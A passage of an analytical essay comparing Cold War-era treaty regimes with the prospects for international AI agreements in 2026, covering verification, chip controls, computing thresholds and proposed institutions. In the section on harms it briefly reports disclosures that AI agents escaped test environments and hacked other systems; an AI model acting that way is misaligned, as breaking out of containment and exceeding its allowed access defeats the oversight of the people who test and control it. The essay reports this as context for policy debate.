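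Gail Osherenko and Young found leadership of this kind in their 1993 study of how regimes form. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn 1995) reports that individuals led at crucial moments in virtually every successful case. The finding is less informative than it sounds, since a historian looking back at a successful negotiation will nearly always find someone who mattered. Failed negotiations also had leaders, such as Bernard Baruch, who had an ambitious plan and the backing of the strongest country in the world.

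Levy and colleagues find little support for an older theory that a single dominant state has to create each regime. They also stress luck. For example, the First World War interrupted talks on Svalbard, a group of Arctic islands, for six years, and the regime states created in 1920 differed radically from the 1914 proposals.

Negotiators can also link issues, so that a state that loses on one gains on another. The IAEA's exchange of assistance for inspection is the clearest example among the four regimes. The Law of the Sea Convention was a much larger package, and Rabitz credits its breadth with helping the parties trade concessions. But a package holds together only if no state can get the part it wants elsewhere. Reagan took the navigation rules without the mining rules, and many governments got American reactors without going through the IAEA.

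### Agreements that states can check

A state that likes the terms of an agreement may still fear that its rival will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection would solve this problem, except that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

A simplified version of their model shows how much detection matters. A state that promised not to arm keeps its word if

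(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the state would lose if its cheating were discovered, G is what it would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ = 0.1, S = 100, G = 300 and k = 5. The expected gain from cheating, net of k, is then 25. The expected loss is 28 if τ is 0.2, so the state keeps its promise, but only 19 if τ is 0.1, so it cheats.

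Letting inspectors in raises τ, but it may weaken the inspected state in a war. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements when states can see enough without inspectors, or when inspectors would learn little else of military use. Their evidence from the 1920s and 1930s fits this well. The naval powers limited battleships without inspection, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of such large ships. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch from civil to military production and only inspectors could have checked. The British government resisted inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks of weapons were.

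American and Soviet negotiators needed a way to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without exposing other military secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive plants. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

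Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further difficulty in *Dual Use Deception*. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. This was hardly a problem for bombs in orbit, which had no civilian use, but it was central to the IAEA's work.

The need for inspection also depends on how much states could gain from the weapons they give up. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without inspection, because they had little to gain from putting them there. If orbital bombs had been decisive weapons, they would probably have insisted on inspection.

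### Lasting rules and harder bargaining

Brennan and Buchanan expected permanent rules to be easier to agree on, because nobody can predict the distant future. In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon argued nearly the opposite, that states have more reason to hold out for good terms when they expect an agreement to last, because they will have to live with those terms for a long time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces the tension between shared gains and each side's wish for the best terms back to Thomas Schelling.

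Suppose a government can accept an agreement worth 50 a year now, or hold out for a year, at a cost of 20, in the hope of getting 55 a year. If the agreement lasts one year, the better terms add only 5, so holding out makes no sense. If it lasts thirty years, they add 150 in total, ignoring interest, and the cost of holding out looks small.

Both arguments can be right, because a longer agreement covers more years that nobody can foresee and also raises the value of every advantage a government can already see. Industrial states in the 1970s believed they could see many such advantages, which may be one reason the seabed talks took nine years.

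Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, used a random sample of agreements from the main areas of international relations to test how governments deal with this problem. Governments were more likely to limit how long an agreement lasted when its subject was more uncertain and when they were more averse to risk. This is evidence against the simple version of the veil. Governments that can't predict the effects of a rule may still agree to it, but they tend to avoid committing permanently.

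The five-year balloon ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both fit this pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years because countries such as Italy and West Germany resisted a permanent commitment, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The Outer Space Treaty has no end date, but any party can leave on a year's notice, which gives a nervous government similar protection. The Antarctic Treaty is the exception because it has no end date and no comparably easy exit.

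A time limit makes a treaty easier to sign, but the treaty may lapse just when it starts to matter. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons, for example, expired before any country had bombers.

### The four regimes compared

Levy and colleagues warn against looking for necessary conditions, because states can reach agreement by several routes. The scores below are rough judgements about the period when states agreed on each founding text.

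| Condition | Antarctica, 1959 | Outer space, 1967 | IAEA, 1957 | Seabed, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear who would gain | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Unclear how much was at stake | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Low expected value | Yes | Yes | No | No, but yes by 1994 |
| Few capable states, in control of the terms | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mutual fear | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leadership by a major power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not after 1981 |
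| Linked issues | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Easy inspection | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Both superpowers joined | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Uncertainty about the size of the stakes was at least partly present in all four cases, so it can't explain why the seabed turned out differently. Uncertainty about who would gain is a better explanation, but the IAEA's founders reached agreement without it. India knew it would receive assistance, and the United States knew it would supply it. The seabed regime had easy inspection and linked issues, but these were not enough to make it succeed.

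Fear and leadership by a major power best fit the outcomes, but four cases are too few to establish much, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed although both were present.

A more modest reading fits all five cases. In Antarctica and in space, the superpowers gave up things they did not expect to need. The states that joined the IAEA gave up more, or promised to share more, and got something they wanted in exchange. The Soviet Union in 1946 and the United States in 1982 each faced terms that required a large sacrifice and offered too little in return.

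## Whether the same conditions hold for AI

People who work on AI often doubt that governments could agree even on general principles, because the great powers distrust each other. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) responds with the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which governments signed before anyone had walked on the Moon, at a time "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". Harding admits that the treaty doesn't deal with debris or cheap private rockets, but thinks the drafters were right to settle for a limited text when they couldn't predict everything.

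Harding is right that hostility alone does not rule out agreement, and the Antarctic Treaty supports this. But in 1967 the superpowers gave up orbital bombs, which American analysts had judged a poor weapon, and land on the Moon that nobody could use. Harding credits much of the success to leadership, starting with Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing. The essay's other examples of leadership include British rules on embryo research and the Clinton administration's arrangements for internet domain names, neither of which required winning over a military rival.

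A second argument for transfer is that advanced AI depends on hardware that can be inspected. Only a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, can train the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, describes proposals to treat these chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and few firms can make the best ones.

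### A technology without a boundary

The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60°S, and its members could carry on as before everywhere else. AI has no such boundary because it is a general-purpose technology, and a bank, a hospital and an army may all use the same model.

Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology.

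| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which states can accept | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". In this zone, states need close inspection to catch cheating, but it would expose too much else. Nuclear technology is outside this zone because it has few uses. An inspector who goes through a reactor's fuel records learns little about the country's tanks or car industry.

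AI as a whole has both features of the dead zone. A model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intelligence reports, and an inspector who saw enough of a company's work to rule out military use would also see its trade secrets.

However, Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides the outcome, and they deliberately leave politics out of their theory. Space technology is also in their dead zone, yet the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit. The theory fits the superpowers' failed talks on anti-satellite weapons much better, so what a rule forbids can matter as much as the technology it concerns.

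A treaty could also limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, whatever the model's purpose, so that inspectors would not have to tell a military project from a civilian one. The American plan of 1946 proposed to outlaw every nationally owned enrichment plant for a similar reason. But such a limit would also restrict medical research and ordinary business, which is the outcome governments most want to avoid.

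### Leicht's case for waiting

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that meaningful agreements before powerful AI arrives are "nearly impossible". The United States has most of the companies that build frontier models, so it can regulate them through its own laws and needs little from anyone else. China can't lead instead, because countries that followed it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Smaller powers have no leverage and know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain.

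Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. An American export plan once sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with India in the second and the European Union split between two. Governments didn't fight hard over their places, which Leicht takes as a sign that they didn't understand the stakes. When a government decides that AI is important, its priorities change, and a half-finished agreement may no longer suit it. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets and nearly failed once AI became a political issue.

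Leicht therefore expects agreements to come out of crises, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships. In Leicht's view, experts should prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit, and should brief likely mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar. Leicht warns that unprepared leaders may repeat the mistakes of the Treaty of Versailles.

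The argument about incentives is strong, but the one about speed is weaker because states sometimes agree on treaties quickly. The Outer Space Treaty took about seven months from Johnson's proposal to the General Assembly's approval, since the two main parties already agreed on most of it. The seabed talks took nine years because the parties wanted different things.

Leicht's examples of reactive agreements are less encouraging than they look. The naval powers could see one another's battleships under construction, which made the 1922 limits much easier to check than limits on AI would be. Leicht's preferred model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years. The most serious objection is that a bad enough first disaster might leave nobody able to react. Leicht partly concedes this, noting that governments that wait for a clear picture may be too late.

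### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Leicht wrote before the American and Chinese governments held their talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

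The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council still used "AI" when it announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety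 cooperation* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview: that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" may start without a human. The second version would allow much that the first forbids. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

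These talks count somewhat against Leicht's argument, because no catastrophe forced them. But they have produced a way to respond to incidents and a principle without inspections to check compliance, and they came from bilateral deal-making, the only kind Leicht thought Washington would accept.

### Doubt about who will win

American officials sound confident that their country is ahead. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In September Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state that rates its chances of winning a two-way race at 80% will accept an equal split only if racing would consume the equivalent of at least 30% of the prize.

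Xi, whose country's companies have less access to the best chips, talks more about cooperation. Britain similarly became readier to ban bombing from the air once it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. Xi's position may also be good diplomacy, since China gives up little by calling for cooperation while the United States is refusing.

American confidence may be misplaced. Bessent's estimate covered only chips, and a good model needs more than chips. *The Nuclear Analogy* cites Toby Ord's research on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its extreme security. Ord expects the main ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, leaving rivals close behind the leader.

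It is also unclear what the winner would get, which might be a lasting military advantage or a few months of better software. This uncertainty may not help negotiators much, because a government that thinks it is ahead may hold out for the chance of an enormous prize, as American companies did over the seabed on much weaker evidence.

If the gap did close, Washington might find an agreement more attractive, but the race could become more dangerous in the meantime. *The Nuclear Analogy* describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can also raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

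### What AI is worth now

AI differs sharply from Antarctica and the Moon in its present value. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it, and remarks by Xi and Trump suggest that neither would readily give it up. Xi told the Shenzhen meeting that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Trump described AI as "almost completely good", but with "some bad elements".

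The best counterexample is atomic energy, where governments accepted some inspection in return for reactors and fuel. Some proposals would similarly offer advanced chips to countries that accept rules on AI.

But such an offer is worth less if the other side can make its own chips. Bessent said that the H200, the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, had attracted few Chinese orders because China was trying to build up its own supply. He also welcomed new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The United States is therefore restricting the chips it would have to offer, and its main rival is learning to manage without them. The bargain might work better with countries that have no chip industry, although their agreement would do little to restrain the two leading countries.

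### How many parties have to agree

The United States and China could settle most of the important questions about frontier AI between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for outer space in 1966. Leicht writes that without the United States most agreements would be "a farce". Harding, by contrast, argued in 2020 that talk of an American-Chinese arms race neglected Europe, Japan and Africa. Leicht is closer to the truth about who can build a frontier model today, but Harding's point has more force for rules about using AI, since every country can write those.

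The number of capable parties may not stay small. Some developers, especially in China, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. An agreement between the United States and China could slow the next generation of models, but it would come too late for those already released. The IAEA had a milder version of this problem, because other countries could learn to build reactors but could not copy a finished one as they can a model.

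### Whether anyone could see a breach

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its power supply is hard to hide, but neither shows what the chips inside are doing. A data centre used to train a forbidden model may look just like one used to serve customers. Chips are also far easier to move secretly than a half-built battleship.

Counting chips is a less reliable measure of danger than weighing plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1960, but better chips and algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less hardware each year, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold for what they checked.

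Closer inspection requires access to the weights and the training process, which both governments increasingly guard as strategic secrets. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification technology, but doubts that suspicious governments would trust it. Even sharing safety methods may be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy* cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technologies required much more trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. In the planned exchange on testing methods, the governments will probably find general information easiest to share.

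Perhaps an agreement could do without inspection. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They regard this as a weakness, but it also shows that governments often sign agreements without inspection. The number of new agreements with independent verification also fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

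An agreement can work without inspection if a little cheating is tolerable. In 1967 American officials could argue that a few hidden bombs in orbit would not matter. It would be hard to argue the same about a secret project to build an AI system more capable than anyone else's.

### The companies

AI companies are in a much stronger position than the space companies of 1963. They build the leading models, employ most of the people who understand them and can lobby against rules they dislike. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Elon Musk sat with the two presidents at the main table of the September state dinner.

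But according to the same report, people inside the American technology industry had been calling for slower development because they feared losing control of AI, and Trump and Xi rebuffed them. A company that worries about safety but does not want to fall behind has good reason to want a rule that binds its competitors. It may also hope that the rule will keep smaller competitors out.

Governments can override companies when they think security is at stake. The Commerce Department imposed the latest American chip restrictions even though they cost Nvidia sales. Commercial interests make an agreement harder, but in the autumn of 2026 the larger obstacle was that neither president wanted to slow down.

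### Fear, shared or separate

The US and Chinese governments both say they are worried about AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that it should stay under human control. Bessent spoke of keeping human judgement in command, but he also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. Both sides have a reason to stop if they fear that nobody can control AI, but fearing an opponent's AI is a reason to build more of their own.

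*The Nuclear Analogy* reports Boudreaux's view that agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean for AI. Boudreaux adds that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, as several American ideas would.

Agreements to communicate can lead to agreements on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and backed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that October. The incident channel could help in the same way, by giving officials practice in admitting problems to each other. But both steps in 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

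### Would rules still come before the harm?

AI has already caused some harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and hacked other systems (Reuters, December 2026). These incidents were far smaller in scale than what people fear most, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

Wan and colleagues describe a much deadlier case. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation which found that Maven, an AI-based system the Pentagon uses, had probably relied on old data that listed the school as a military site. AI's share of the blame is debatable, since American officials also blamed outdated maps after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy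 in Belgrade in 1999. Wan and colleagues argue that AI made the error worse because decisions came so fast that people in effect deferred to the machine.

A new rule on AI in targeting or hacking would therefore be at least partly a reaction to harm that has already happened. A rule against losing control of a far more capable system would still be anticipatory, because that harm has not occurred on a large scale. Space law was mixed in the same way. States banned nuclear explosions in space after some had been carried out, but they banned stationing nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had done it.

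Small incidents could help negotiators by creating alarm, which is usually missing when agreements are negotiated early. They could also make officials less worried. Leicht observes that policymakers get used to progress in AI, so each new development is less likely to alarm them. An agent that escapes and does little damage may persuade some officials that escapes are manageable.

### Narrow uses

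The older regimes give more reason for optimism about bans on particular uses of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The scores below are rough judgements that compare a ban on AI making that decision with rules for AI as a whole and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves.

| Condition | AI as a whole | Autonomous weapons | AI launching nuclear weapons |
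|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about who will win | Partly | Partly | No real race |
| Low present value | No | No | Yes |
| Few parties | Only at the frontier | No | Yes |
| Visible breaches | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Weak private interests | No | No | Yes |
| Shared fear | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, hardly any of their leaders would want software to decide whether to use them, and no company's business depends on it doing so. Outsiders could not easily check the software in a command bunker, so a promise to keep that decision with humans would depend mainly on each government's own caution, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did.

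Military judgements change, so a ban agreed while automatic nuclear retaliation looks foolish could make it harder to adopt later, when faster missiles might make it look prudent. The idea of automatic retaliation is not far-fetched. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to transmit launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, though it reportedly still needed a small crew.

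Banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would require a large sacrifice even though it has not been deployed, because governments and companies expect so much from it. In this respect it resembles the seabed as negotiators imagined it in the 1970s more than the Moon in 1967.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case than nuclear launch. Wan and colleagues see a chance to limit them before armies come to depend on them, but time to do so is already running out. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. Drones also fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, since many military drones look like civilian ones.

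Wan and colleagues suggest going ahead without the major powers, as supporters of the 2008 cluster munitions convention did. Those supporters agreed on a goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The convention attracted 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. It has made using the weapons more embarrassing, but Russia and Ukraine have both used them, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025 because it wanted them available for its defence. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence armies that have other options, but it would probably have less effect on a country that feared invasion.

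The principle that Bessent announced in November would be easier for the major powers to accept, partly because it requires so little. According to Wan and colleagues, people were involved in the strike on Minab and relied on the system's output. A rule that required only human involvement would have permitted the strike. To prevent a similar mistake, the rule would have to specify what the person must check and how much time they must have.

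## AI agreements and institutions modelled on these regimes

Most plans for governing AI internationally would do much more than ban a single use. They usually take a mechanism from an older regime, such as IAEA inspections, and apply it to the largest AI models.

Many plans decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Developers can estimate this amount before training, but they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. The thresholds below come from *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such plans by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025).

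| Plan or law | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ |
| Bilge's draft treaty, for models that only a joint international laboratory could train | 10²³ |
| Trager and others' plan to certify states | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked | 10²⁶ |

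The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. A limit of 10²¹ would have covered GPT-2, a crude text generator that OpenAI released in 2019.

### An inspection agency, with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024) sets out the fullest design for an "IAEA for AI" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The design has four institutions: regulation within each country, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

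Under this plan a company would notify its government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and submit a risk assessment. Regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission. The agency would write common standards, check that governments and companies followed them, and help other countries benefit from AI. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct, and would inspect the largest data centres only much later. Belfield notes that the IAEA also took years to get its main inspection rules.

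Some checks would not require a visit. To find out where a chip is, an inspector could send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

The incentive to join would be access to hardware. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards, and members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not get round this by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years. The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear goods. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making these chips, whereas each item that the Nuclear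 Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Critics object that AI is software, which nobody can lock up like uranium. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely for much the same reason, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield gives the usual reply that inspectors can watch the hardware. This works for new models but not for those already in circulation. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

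China is a bigger difficulty. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and exclude China. In response to the objection that this would antagonise China, Belfield argues that export controls already cut it off and the agreement would offer a way back in. That offer becomes less attractive as China builds its own chip supply, and it would probably work best on countries that import chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

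In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) wants a body like the IAEA for a different reason. Countries without large data centres depend on models whose weights anyone can download, and restricting those models would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. Gomes would keep the models available and put the controls in the chips, which would certify what they run and limit uncertified computation. This partly meets Kozyulin's objection, although chips already in use lack these features.

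The idea has political support. A candidate for UN secretary-general called in September for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in July, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

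### States that answer for their companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. A state would license companies to train models above a threshold, and cloud providers would refuse to serve unlicensed companies. The organisation would check the state's rules and enforcement rather than inspect each data centre. The government would answer for its companies, as under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but the proposal adds a penalty for failure by requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

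Belfield compares this design with the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Companies would not face foreign inspectors, which may make the design easier to accept. A government could still pass good rules and enforce them weakly, and the trade restriction is meant to deter that. Scholefield and colleagues think the threat could be powerful if the leading AI states adopted it. Without them it would have little force, since few countries would give up American and Chinese AI products to punish the two governments whose compliance matters most.

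Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", which also relies on governments to control developers. It would cover both military and civilian models and would need both the United States and China. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set the threshold and periodically examine models above it during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would examine the company's security and management, and cloud providers would report their customers' computing use. An international body might carry out inspections so that rivals would not have to trust each other's claims.

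Testing is the weak point. The British institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues therefore add the audits, and would let institutes require a "safety case", a structured argument by the developer that the risk is below a set level. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, but somebody still has to judge the argument. A national institute with the power to stop its own country's leading company would face strong pressure not to use it. As incentives to join, Scholefield and colleagues favour trade benefits and a share in AI's gains.

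### Principles first, details later

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 works this way. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have outlined a framework convention for AI with nine possible protocols. Levels of risk, rather than amounts of computation, would trigger its restrictions. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models whose risk was "unacceptable" until adequate controls existed.

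States can join such a treaty without taking on much at first, since the demanding duties come later, and Villalobos and Maas would add market access and shared benefits as rewards. They accept that a convention could be too broad to achieve anything. To prevent this, they propose listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, and settling early who will verify compliance. But setting dates does not ensure that states will agree. The Antarctic mining convention left liability to a later protocol, which nobody ever wrote. Separate conventions on liability and registration did follow the Outer Space Treaty within a decade, but both dealt with matters on which the superpowers had little to lose.

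Other researchers, including Huw Roberts, consider any treaty unrealistic for now and would strengthen existing standards bodies and voluntary codes instead.

### Sharing the benefits

The common heritage principle is harder to apply to AI than to the seabed, because companies own their models, whereas nobody owned the nodules before a company collected them. Supporters of sharing can reply that companies trained the models on text and images that people all over the world produced.

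Most proposals avoid the question of ownership. Belfield would have the International AI Agency also spread the technology, as the IAEA does, by providing training and computing equipment. France's national AI commission recommended a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, along with a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. China also promised developing countries better access in its 2025 plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. These offers could attract states that have no frontier companies. States with frontier companies would be paying for them, as the United States would have paid for the Enterprise, and would want something in return.

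In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and others suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, for example those above 1% of the world's annual output (more than $1 trillion). This applies the veil of uncertainty to firms, since the promise costs them little as long as none expects to earn that much. A company that did earn that much would have a strong reason to try to escape the promise, so the proposal relies on a binding contract rather than just a pledge.

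In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, proposed Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites and shared the benefits among its investors. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat managed the system and at first held 61% of the shares, but the United States accepted less control under the permanent agreement of 1973. In an AI version, allies would invest in a project led by the United States and share its decisions and products. The project would start when the countries decided to build such a system together, rather than when AI reached a computing threshold.

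The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik. That split did no harm in satellite telephony, but a race between two blocs to build the most powerful AI might. Belfield, who proposes a similar project among allies, replies that such a project would still be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or to one government. That may be true, but it would not prevent a race with China if China were excluded.

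### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body can inspect an AI company or stop a training run.

| Body or agreement | Binding? | Major states |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Open to all UN members' experts, but the United States voted against appointing the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Nearly 170 states attended |
| Network of national AI institutes | No | Founders include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China |
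| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, for states that ratify, once five have done so | Signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China |
| China-U.S. AI Dialogue | No | China and the United States |
| Paris Declaration | No | Britain, France, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China |

The UN panel has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel must be attuned to politics for governments to use its work, and free of political influence for its science to be credible. The panel's preliminary report in July described the dilemma behind every anticipatory regime, that policymakers need evidence but it may be "too late to act" once the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

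The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The EU and Australia wanted to base AI rules on human rights, which the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that access to the technology was the only recurring theme likely to produce commitments. New co-chairs are preparing the next session, to be held in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to build it around the panel's findings.

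The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, compares testing methods. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and does not limit how capable a model may be.

Governments came closer to the IAEA model in September, when leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI models before release. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached agreed capability levels. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when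 it was published, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training. The signatories will also publish test results in a common format and share reports of serious incidents. They promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

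On 24 November 2026 Euronews reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a global framework for AI risks within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker an agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

### How a computing threshold goes out of date

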